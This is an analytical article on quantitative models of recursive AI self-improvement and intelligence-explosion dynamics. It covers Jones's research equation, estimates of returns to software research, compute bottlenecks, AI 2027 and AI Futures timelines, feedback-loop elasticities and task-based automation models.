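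Amdahl's law may understate what AI can do before full automation, since it assumes the project stays the same. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions the counterpoint, known as Gustafson's law, that people can use extra capacity to take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. A laboratory with plenty of AI coders but few people with good judgement might run many more routine experiments and rely less on choosing the right ones. That would be wasteful by today's standards but could still speed up progress.

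The law can also give a reason to doubt that full automation is the important level. If 5 per cent of a project's time is spent waiting for training runs that nobody can shorten, automating everything else makes the project only 17 times as fast. Replacing the last human researcher wouldn't remove that limit. Chan and colleagues think that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough elsewhere, but they note that we lack data on which tasks will stay hard and how much they will slow research.

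### What would make a true jump

For research to jump in speed, f or s would have to jump. This could happen if many tasks depended on a single missing ability. Suppose AI does half of the work in AI research, and nearly all of the rest depends on judging which results to trust. A new model with this ability could raise AI's share from 50 to 99 per cent, and research would go from 2 to 50 times its original speed. This is a version of Yudkowsky's last gear. The ability would have to arrive nearly complete, because a model that could judge half of the results well would already have taken over some of the work.

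A change in the rules could also cause a jump. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between AI being able to do research and AI actually doing it, since regulation or slow adoption might keep people doing the work. Suppose a company's AI could do all the work, but staff still review every change, which takes 10 per cent of the original working time. If the company hands the reviews over to the AI, work goes from 9.2 to 100 times its original speed overnight, even though the AI is no more capable than before. The same thing happens in Christiano's exception, where governments ban automated research and later lift the ban.

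### Who needs one

Yudkowsky needs a capability threshold for the last gear and for his prediction of a sudden takeoff, but not for his argument that self-improvement can sustain itself. Bostrom needs one only if the changes he expects at human level are sudden, and Christiano and Hanson don't need one. Good and Chalmers start from a machine that is better than people at designing machines, but their arguments don't require progress to be steady until that machine arrives.

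Most of the forecasters use levels to make their questions precise. Clark has to say what event he is predicting, and Grace and colleagues had to give their respondents a common starting point. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how Davidson's model and GATE, a later model by Epoch AI, split AI research into many tasks and estimate the increase in effective compute needed to go from automating 20 per cent of them to automating all of them. In both models, AI can speed up research along the way, so acceleration doesn't have to start at either end of that range. Burtsev also marks human-level AI and superintelligence on his scale of capability, but only to measure how long AI takes to get from one to the other.

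Other researchers begin their calculations at full automation. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that progress in AI software would then be between 2 and 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. Part of that speed-up would have come earlier, from AI that had already taken over most of the work, so even at the median estimate the jump at full automation would be smaller than eightfold.

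## Models that begin with full automation of AI research

Starting a model at full automation makes the mathematics much simpler. While people and AI share the research, a forecaster has to know which tasks AI can do and how much the remaining tasks slow progress. Once AI does all the research, the amount of research labour depends only on how good the software is and how many chips it runs on.

### Jones's equation

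Most of these models build on Charles Jones's economic model of research:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ reflects duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if λ is 0.6, it increases the speed by only about 52 per cent. The exponent β reflects ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.3, the percentage growth rate that the same researchers can achieve falls by 19 per cent each time A doubles.

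When people do the research, L depends on hiring. Suppose instead that AI supplies all the labour and runs on a fixed stock of compute, C. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so L = CA. The equation becomes:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This has the form dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β, so growth accelerates when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is greater than 1. In that case, the labour that better software adds more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find.

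Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses λ = 0.6 and a first doubling of 4 months.

| β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to improve 32-fold | Time to improve 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.81 | 14 months | 19 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 1.23 | 32 months | 121 months |

In the top row, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that even infinitely many doublings would take about 21 months in total. The equation reaches infinity at that point, but real software would hit some limit first. In the bottom row, progress never stops, but a thousandfold improvement takes ten years.

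The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. If λ were 0.2 and β were 0.1, r would still be 2, but each doubling would take 0.93 times as long as the last and the formal limit would come after 60 months instead of 21.

### Estimating r

If research labour and efficiency both grow steadily, efficiency grows r times as fast as labour. Researchers can therefore estimate r from past growth rates without knowing λ or β separately. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that r could be high enough for AI progress to accelerate after full automation. According to Forethought, they relied heavily on estimates by Epoch AI, which put r at about 1.4 for the efficiency of training computer vision models. For the efficiency of running other software, Epoch AI estimated r at 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for programs that solve logical formulas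 and 3.5 for general problem solvers.

Davidson and Tom Houlden then adjusted the computer vision figure to fit a world where AI has automated its own research and compute has stopped growing:

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Starting figure from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
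| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers lose the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software improves before 2030 | 1.2 |

Their final range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that progress would at first accelerate at about 60 per cent, which follows directly from the range because roughly three-fifths of it lies above 1 on the logarithmic scale they use. Several of the adjustments are large enough to change whether progress accelerates or fizzles out. If the gain from more capable models were 1.4-fold instead of twofold, and nothing else changed before the last step, r would end up below 1.

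*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is more critical of this approach. It finds suggestive evidence that r exceeds 1 in several areas of AI, but argues that the data are weak, the models are misspecified, and targeted experiments would help more than more estimates from historical data.

### How many years fit into one

Davidson and Houlden estimate how much progress such an acceleration would deliver. Their simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour rises 900-fold, but progress speeds up by much less, because experiments still need compute and many researchers duplicate one another's work. In their simple economic calculation, faster thinking multiplies the pace by 5.5 and the extra copies multiply it by 2.8, or 15 in total. Surveys of AI researchers implied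 speed-ups of between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden use a deliberately cautious median of 8.

They also guessed where improvement would stop. A human lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10^24 computing operations, and they assumed that training the first fully automated researcher would take about 10^28, so matching the brain's efficiency would be an improvement of 4 factors of ten. Better data and learning methods might then add another 4 to 10 factors of ten. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimated the total room for improvement at 6 to 16 factors of ten. In the model, r falls steadily as software approaches this limit.

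Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that the process compresses at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it compresses at least ten years into one. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

In their median case, Davidson and Houlden assume that software had been doubling every three months, so an eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to 11 days. Doublings get slightly shorter until the ninth, which takes about 10 days. By then r has fallen below 1, so later doublings take longer, and the 26th takes more than a month. Software doubles about 26 times in the year, which would have taken six and a half years at the old pace. Because Davidson and Houlden credit software with only half of recent AI progress, this counts as a little over three years of overall progress.

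If the pace had stayed eight times as fast all year, there would have been 32 doublings. If the AI workforce had stayed at its initial size, there would have been about 11, because ideas would have kept getting harder to find. So in the median case, the feedback loop mostly keeps the initial boost from fading and adds little further acceleration. The more dramatic outcomes require a larger initial boost, a higher r or more distant limits.

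### Models with several milestones

Davidson's 2023 framework covers the earlier period from 20 per cent automation to full automation. The share of tasks automated and the compute available determine how much research gets done, and an equation like Jones's gives the resulting improvement in software. The framework also includes hardware research and rising spending on compute. With Davidson's original settings, it predicted human-level AI in 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that compute and algorithms have improved faster than he assumed, and that updated data move the prediction to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

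For AI 2027's takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland guessed how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI and on fixed hardware, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Time people alone would need to reach the next | Speed of software progress with AI's help | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years, or none at all (15% chance) | 5 times | March 2027 (assumed) |
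| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25 times | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years | 250 times | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence in every field | – | 2,000 times | April 2028 |

In the forecast, AI research is fully automated once there is a superhuman AI researcher. The work that follows would take humans 19 years. At 25 times the human pace it would take nine months, and at 250 times, less than one month. If the pace rises gradually from 25 to 250 times, as the forecast assumes, the work would take about four months.

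The medians are very uncertain. The 80 per cent range for how long the last step would take people working without AI ran from 2.4 years to a million years, and the range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100. Davidson and Houlden estimate that their model gives about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median, so the two forecasts disagree less than their headline results suggest.

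#### How the dates moved

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the scenario's timeline matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but the team still considered the scenario's year one of the most likely. In May 2025, Lifland revised AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) in response to criticism. The revision moved his forecast later by a noticeable but modest amount.

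In December 2025, the team made a larger change, replacing its earlier work with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. AI first automates coding, then gains "research taste", the team's term for skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, and finally improves itself without human researchers. The fastest takeoffs usually happen when research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh ideas getting harder to find. In other simulations, the acceleration fades until the company gets more compute. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26 per cent chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, which he raised to 30 per cent after considering factors outside the model.

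The AI Futures Project said the new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Most of the change came from better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and less of it came from new evidence about AI itself. Much of the modelling change was a lower estimate of how much AI would help with research before full automation.

The new model is also sensitive to its assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the new model has 33 parameters, compared with 8 in METR's alternative. One of the 33 sets whether each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier than the last, and changing it could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

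Forecasts moved earlier again in 2026, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then relied less on time horizons, which it said had "huge weaknesses", and gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI already doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would amount to full automation of coding. On these guesses, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months from mid-2026. The update also estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in AI 2027.

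### Experiments need compute

A company with a million AI researchers and no spare chips can't test many ideas. How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour. The higher σ is, the more easily one can replace the other. They derive a different condition for explosive growth in each range of σ, assuming that compute stays fixed:

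| σ | Condition for explosive growth | If λ = 0.6 and compute and labour count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β | β must be below 0.6 |
| Exactly 1 | λ × labour's share > β | β must be below 0.3 |
| Below 1 | β < 0 | Ideas must get easier to find |

Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is exactly 1. The earlier example with β = 0.3 reached infinity in 21 months when labour was the only input. Under this assumption, if compute counts for half of research, the same λ and β produce steady exponential growth.

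If σ is below 1, compute eventually limits research however much labour there is. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could also cause an explosion.

A large temporary speed-up is still possible, though. Suppose compute and labour start equally important and σ is 0.8. Raising labour 900-fold then increases effective research effort about eightfold, and unlimited labour increases it 16-fold. If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double it. How tight the compute bottleneck is therefore matters more for the first months of a takeoff than whether there is one.

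#### Two estimates of σ

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that would suggest compute and employees can replace each other. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, well above 1.

They then counted near-frontier experiments, meaning tests at nearly the size of the best models, instead of raw compute. These experiments need more compute as the best models grow, and the cost of each one rose faster than wages. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

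The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure for how OpenAI divided its compute between research and training in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

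The second estimate is also in some tension with the history of the field. Davidson and Houlden agree that rising compute hasn't let companies run more near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving quickly as research teams grew. If extra researchers were useless without more of these experiments, progress should have slowed as ideas got harder to find.

Researchers could get around the compute bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If they can predict the behaviour of a full-sized model from a test a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand times as many useful tests. A fixed advantage like this doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's conditions, but one that grew as AI improved would loosen the constraint. Lifland also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs less compute. Both replies are plausible, but neither is backed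 by a measurement of how far AI labour could substitute for compute.

### Gains that depend on scale

A better algorithm may save a large share of the compute in a huge training run but very little in a small one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern in two of the field's most important advances. One was the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which today's language models use. The other was a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. Developers using the most compute became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while those with small models gained far less.

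If progress mostly works this way, a company that stops adding chips may also run short of algorithmic gains. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which training compute caps the gains from better algorithms. Suppose a company has enough compute to exploit a tenfold improvement. If its AI researchers discover a thousandfold improvement, capabilities rise only as much as they would from a tenfold one, and the company needs new data centres to benefit from the rest.

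*Algorithmic progress in language models*, an earlier paper from 2024, looked for changes in how steeply performance improves with scale and judged that they contributed negligibly to progress. Cunningham and colleagues, however, consider it conclusively shown that past progress produced larger gains at large scales.

A software explosion runs on a fixed stock of chips, and the size of that stock matters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that if gains depend on scale, a larger constant compute budget may allow more improvement. A company that automates research with enormous data centres could therefore have plenty of gains left to find. Davidson and Houlden partly allow for this dependence on scale by cutting r from 3 to 1.7 when hardware is fixed, but they base that adjustment on a comparison of two estimates of progress in image recognition, which may not carry over to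 language models.

### Retraining takes time

Many software improvements help only after the company trains a new model, and a company whose training runs take three months can't train one every 11 days.

Davidson and Houlden reply that a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. They tested a version in which training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. They roughly estimate that, when progress is accelerating, software has to double about five times before the pace doubles. Shortening training runs raises this to six. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changed.

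When the AI Futures Project began simulating training runs explicitly in 2026, its takeoffs became somewhat slower, and very fast ones became less likely. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that there may be similar delays its authors haven't thought of. One of them, Brendan, therefore gave a 25 per cent chance to unknown delays that would make the step from automated coding to expert-level AI in virtually every field take at least six months.

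### Where the model starts

Full automation could mean replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI system or with a million much better ones, so modellers who start there have to choose a version. Davidson and Houlden explain that if they start with the weaker version, the explosion begins slowly and their assumption of fixed compute becomes unrealistic. Starting with the stronger version would leave out much of the explosion, because it would already have happened.

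Starting at full automation also affects how much progress is left, because earlier systems will already have found many of the easier improvements, and this lowers r. Davidson and Houlden tried a version that starts with a 10 per cent boost from current AI and builds up to the full speed-up over five years. The estimated chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rose from 17 to 32 per cent. They think this is because starting earlier led them to use a higher r and leave more room for improvement.

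Whitfill and Wu make a small change to the standard model that shows why the preceding years matter. They keep human researchers in the equation, so that L = H + CA, where H is human labour and AI can already do everything a researcher does. Assume that H and compute are fixed, and that compute for experiments isn't a bottleneck. If AI supplies a share s of the labour, a 1 per cent improvement in software raises total labour by only s per cent. Growth accelerates when sλ is greater than β or, equivalently, when s is greater than 1/r.

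If r is 2, acceleration begins once AI does half the research. If r is 1.2, it begins at 83 per cent, and if r is 1 or less it never begins. The AI can replace any researcher throughout this example, so the starting point depends on r and on how many copies the company can afford to run. With more chips, the same AI would start the acceleration sooner, while people were still doing part of the work.

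## Measuring feedback at any level of capability

In Whitfill and Wu's version of the standard model, progress accelerates once AI supplies more than 1/r of the research labour. Three models from 2026 go further and drop the assumption that AI can do every research task. They measure how strongly improvements in AI feed back into AI research, and researchers can try to estimate this at any stage, including now.

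METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a short note on one of these models, explains that the group behind it avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because its definitions vary so much. The group instead asks whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

### The strength of a loop

Cunningham and colleagues describe each link in the feedback loop by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 per cent change in another. Multiplying these elasticities gives the strength of the loop. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent gain in capability raises research effort by 0.8 per cent. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then raises research effort by 0.4 per cent.

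Efficiency also affects its own growth directly, because ideas get harder to find as it rises. If we put both effects into the equation dA/dt = kA^p, using λ and β from Jones's equation, we get:

p = 1 − β + λxy

Here x is the effect of capability on research effort and y is the effect of efficiency on capability. Progress accelerates when p is greater than 1, so λxy has to be greater than β. Dividing both sides by β gives the condition that Cunningham and colleagues use:

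r × x × y > 1

If AI did all the research and needed only compute, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency would produce 1 per cent more research. Then xy would equal 1, and the general condition would reduce to r > 1, as in the models that start from full automation. When people still do much of the work, xy is usually smaller, so r has to be larger to meet the condition.

The elasticities can change as AI improves, so the product describes the loop only at one moment.

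### An estimate for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r from past growth rates, the conventional approach that Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also describes. They assume that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experimental compute have all tripled each year, so r is 1.

For y, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models Epoch AI has scored, the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 4.5 points for each doubling of compute. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise the index as much as doubling compute does, so they set y to 6.5.

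Nobody has measured x directly, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. The product 1 × x × 6.5 exceeds 1 if x is above 0.154, so their threshold is about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this estimate the loop at Anthropic would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made research about 15 per cent more productive.

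They then compare this with what has happened since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The average gain per point is therefore (ln 4)/16, or about 0.087. The product is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be. For the product to reach 1, those 16 points would have had to make research about 12 times as productive.

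### How much the inputs matter

The fourfold gain is the weakest of these figures. Engineers estimated it themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Even if engineers were four times as productive, research would not be, because it needs compute too.

The estimate of r is not much more certain. The threefold annual gain in efficiency comes from a 2024 study of the main training run, but a 2026 estimate for the whole process of making a model is tenfold. Research inputs may also have grown more than threefold. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months.

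The table changes one input at a time. The uplifts of 1.4 and 2 are the ends of the range in METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, and the fivefold growth in research inputs is hypothetical.

| Input changed | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| AI makes research 1.4 times as productive | 0.14 |
| AI makes research twice as productive | 0.28 |
| Research inputs grow fivefold a year | 0.38 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |

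One plausible change therefore pushes the product past 1, and another cuts it to a quarter. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which means a product of about 0.1 to 0.2. His estimate is close to the table's figures for the smaller uplifts, though he also warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

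Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate x, using companies' research spending. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how much they contribute. We also need to know how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older estimates imply that one point on the index is worth about as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies. At the top of that range, x exceeds 0.154 only if running AI researchers accounts for more than half of research spending. At the bottom, x would be just under 0.154 even if the company spent its whole research budget on running them.

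We can't tell from OpenAI's 100-fold rise how close the company is to that level. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, but OpenAI didn't say what it rose to, and the figure covers only compute, not salaries.

An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. Suppose the first 8 points made research 1.14 times as productive, and the next 8 multiplied its productivity by 3.5. The total gain is still fourfold and the average product is still 0.56, but the product over the last 8 points is 1.02. Cunningham and colleagues think that x is probably rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their estimate is some evidence that acceleration was not yet self-sustaining over the period as a whole, and much weaker evidence about late 2026.

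### Narrow and broad acceleration

The loop only needs AI to get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with this, from broad capabilities, which affect the wider economy. A narrow acceleration could make AI far better at coding, mathematics and other work whose results are easy to check, while its usefulness in hospitals or on building sites improved at an ordinary pace.

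Broad capabilities accelerate too if they keep benefiting enough from better algorithms. Suppose p is 1.2, meaning that the growth rate of efficiency rises by 0.2 per cent for every 1 per cent gain in efficiency. Broad capabilities also accelerate if the benefit to them shrinks by less than 0.2 per cent over the same gain. If it shrinks by more, their growth slows even as algorithms improve ever faster. This could happen if progress in practical fields came to depend on data that companies can collect only slowly.

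Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the division between narrow and broad is a simplification. An AI system that is good only at improving algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every field.

Acceleration can also stall within AI research if AI improves some algorithms and not others. If two necessary processes each use half of the compute, and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Some algorithms are also close to their limits. Code that already gets 50 per cent of the possible performance from a chip can become at most twice as efficient. In these cases, the product could rise above 1 and then fall back, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

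A July 2026 experiment gives a small example of how AI's contribution can run out. METR researchers had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but roughly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain, though their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' result comes from one run on one problem, so it is weak evidence of how newer systems would do on a company's own models.

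### Loops through money and other industries

The analysis so far has held compute fixed, but companies can spend the money they earn from better AI on more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes the others more productive, and higher economic output funds more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

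In their simple simulation, a singularity arrives within six years if AI fully automates software research and automates 5 per cent of the research in other sectors. The simulation starts from full automation of one field, but the general condition doesn't require that. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if AI automates tasks fast enough.

Cunningham and colleagues adapt this approach to show how economic loops could make up for a weak software loop. Their equation adds the strengths of the different loops, so if the software loop has a strength of 0.56, the others need to supply 0.44 to bring the total to 1. We can roughly estimate what this would take at a single company by considering only training compute. Since y is 6.5, each extra point on the index would have to raise the company's spending on training compute by about 7 per cent.

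That requirement isn't very demanding for a company whose revenue depends on having the best model. But the resulting acceleration would not be a software intelligence explosion, because the stock of chips would be growing. It would also be slower, since the company would have to wait for chip factories and data centres.

### Reproducing improvements

Burtsev's proposed reproduction number leads to a similar condition. If we measure AI's ability by the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, the realised gain in research productivity corresponds to λxy and the growing difficulty to β. The reproduction number then equals r × x × y, and 0.56 is a rough estimate of it.

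His model adds the delay between an improvement and the better research it leads to, which helps explain why we can't tell from the speed of progress whether the reproduction number is above 1. In the simplest version of the model, a company that doubles its staff and compute makes progress twice as fast, but it also uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, so the reproduction number stays the same. A rich company could make very rapid progress with a reproduction number of 0.8, even though the effect of each extra improvement would fade.

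A reproduction number above 1 can be hard to notice. Suppose it is 1.2, research is becoming 10 per cent harder each year, and improvements take six months to feed back into research. The effect of an extra improvement then grows by only about 2 per cent a year, which no existing measure of AI progress could detect.

The delay also limits how quickly improvements can build on one another. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month delay, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year, however many researchers the company has. With a three-month delay, the limit is about 5-fold a year. In Ord's analysis, this delay is central to whether growth can become singular.

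Burtsev simulates several strengths of feedback and places human-level AI and superintelligence at fixed points on his capability scale. The peak reproduction numbers in the table follow from his formula.

| Feedback | Peak reproduction number | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Weak | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Moderate | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
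| Strong | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, since Burtsev took the 24 years from expert surveys and chose the strengths of feedback to produce different kinds of takeoff. But the moderate case is a counterexample to the idea that self-improvement takes off at human level. The reproduction number rises above 1 and falls back below it before AI reaches human level, because research gets harder as AI approaches the limit of current methods. Human-level AI still arrives 11 years sooner than it would with no feedback.

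Feedback can also bring superintelligence much sooner without ever reaching the threshold. In the weak case, the reproduction number never exceeds 0.18, yet superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than without feedback.

#### Two laboratories

The table shows the effects of one improvement in the earlier example of two companies, here called laboratories A and B. Each has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own and gains 0.4 units from every unit of improvement at the other.

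| Cycle | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Total | A on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 | 0.34 |

The total grows by 10 per cent each cycle, because every unit leads to 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units in the next. Laboratory A first declines and then recovers as improvements return from B. On its own, it would keep losing 30 per cent each cycle.

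Transfers raise the joint reproduction number only if they run in both directions. If B gains 0.4 from each of A's improvements and A gains 0.2 from each of B's, the joint number is 0.7 plus the square root of 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.98. If B shares nothing, the number falls to 0.7. One laboratory's decision about secrecy could therefore put the whole industry above or below the threshold, even if no AI system's capabilities change.

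In one of Burtsev's simulations, three groups share their results freely. Each has a reproduction number below 1 on its own and puts 20 per cent less effort into research than in his standard case, but they get from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. In another simulation, three secretive laboratories work at full effort and the leader starts with a reproduction number of exactly 1, but the same step takes 6.1 years. Burtsev chose how strongly results transfer between groups, so the simulations show that sharing can matter more than effort, but not that it does in the real industry.

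### When people always have something left to do

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli works out when AI research could explode without full automation. He also wants to avoid the standard model's implication that enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The model implies this because it adds all research labour together.

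Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks. The share that AI can do is:

1 − A^(−μ)

Here μ sets how quickly the share of tasks left to people shrinks as AI technology, A, improves. If μ is 0.5, people do half of the tasks when A is 4, a tenth when A is 100 and a hundredth when A is 10,000, but their share never reaches zero. Better technology also lets AI do more work per unit of compute, at a rate set by another exponent, η.

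Tadepalli defines AI's capability as the share of tasks it can do, and its efficiency as the work it does per unit of compute. His formula for research output shows why both have to improve. The table gives output as a multiple of what the human researchers could produce without AI. It uses his central value of 0.61 for σ, which here measures how easily more work on some tasks can make up for less work on others.

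| Tasks AI can do | AI labour 100 times human labour | 1,000 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 68 | 210 | 310 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 960 | 7,800 | 130,000 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, raising AI labour from 100 to 10,000 times human labour adds almost nothing to output, because the other half still limits research. If AI labour stays at 100 times human labour, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 per cent increases output by less than half, because the same computers have to cover more work. Output keeps growing rapidly only towards the bottom right of the table, where AI labour and the share of tasks AI can do increase together.

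An explosion in this model requires two conditions:

efficiency returns: rη > 1

capability returns: rμ/(1 − σ) > 1

Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles, on fixed chips, when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the limit in the last column of the table doubles for the same increase in effort. If either falls below 1, that side of research eventually holds back the other. If both exceed 1, progress keeps accelerating even though people always have some tasks left, because their share of the tasks shrinks fast enough that they never become the bottleneck.

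#### Estimating the returns

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses the lengths of tasks that METR has timed people doing. He assumes that AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it. From the distribution of task lengths, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work left to people. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software. Comparing this with the growth in research staff gives capability returns of 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

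For efficiency, he averages four estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. The result is a 2.5-fold gain a year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold a year. This gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. He stresses that 49 per cent isn't the probability of an explosion. That figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, which come from weak data that cover different periods.

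The capability estimate depends on very few tasks. Only 15 of the 96 timed tasks took people more than four hours, and these determine the estimate of how much work each doubling of the horizon automates. Counting all tasks longer than one hour lowers the estimated capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, while much of what remains for people in AI research is deciding what to work on. If that is hard for AI for reasons other than task length, the human share of the work could shrink much more slowly.

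Efficiency matters more to the overall result because its central estimate is close to 1. The estimate based on the falling price of running AI models would give returns of 1.36 on its own, while one that counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale would give 0.1. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, more than knowing all the other inputs together would.

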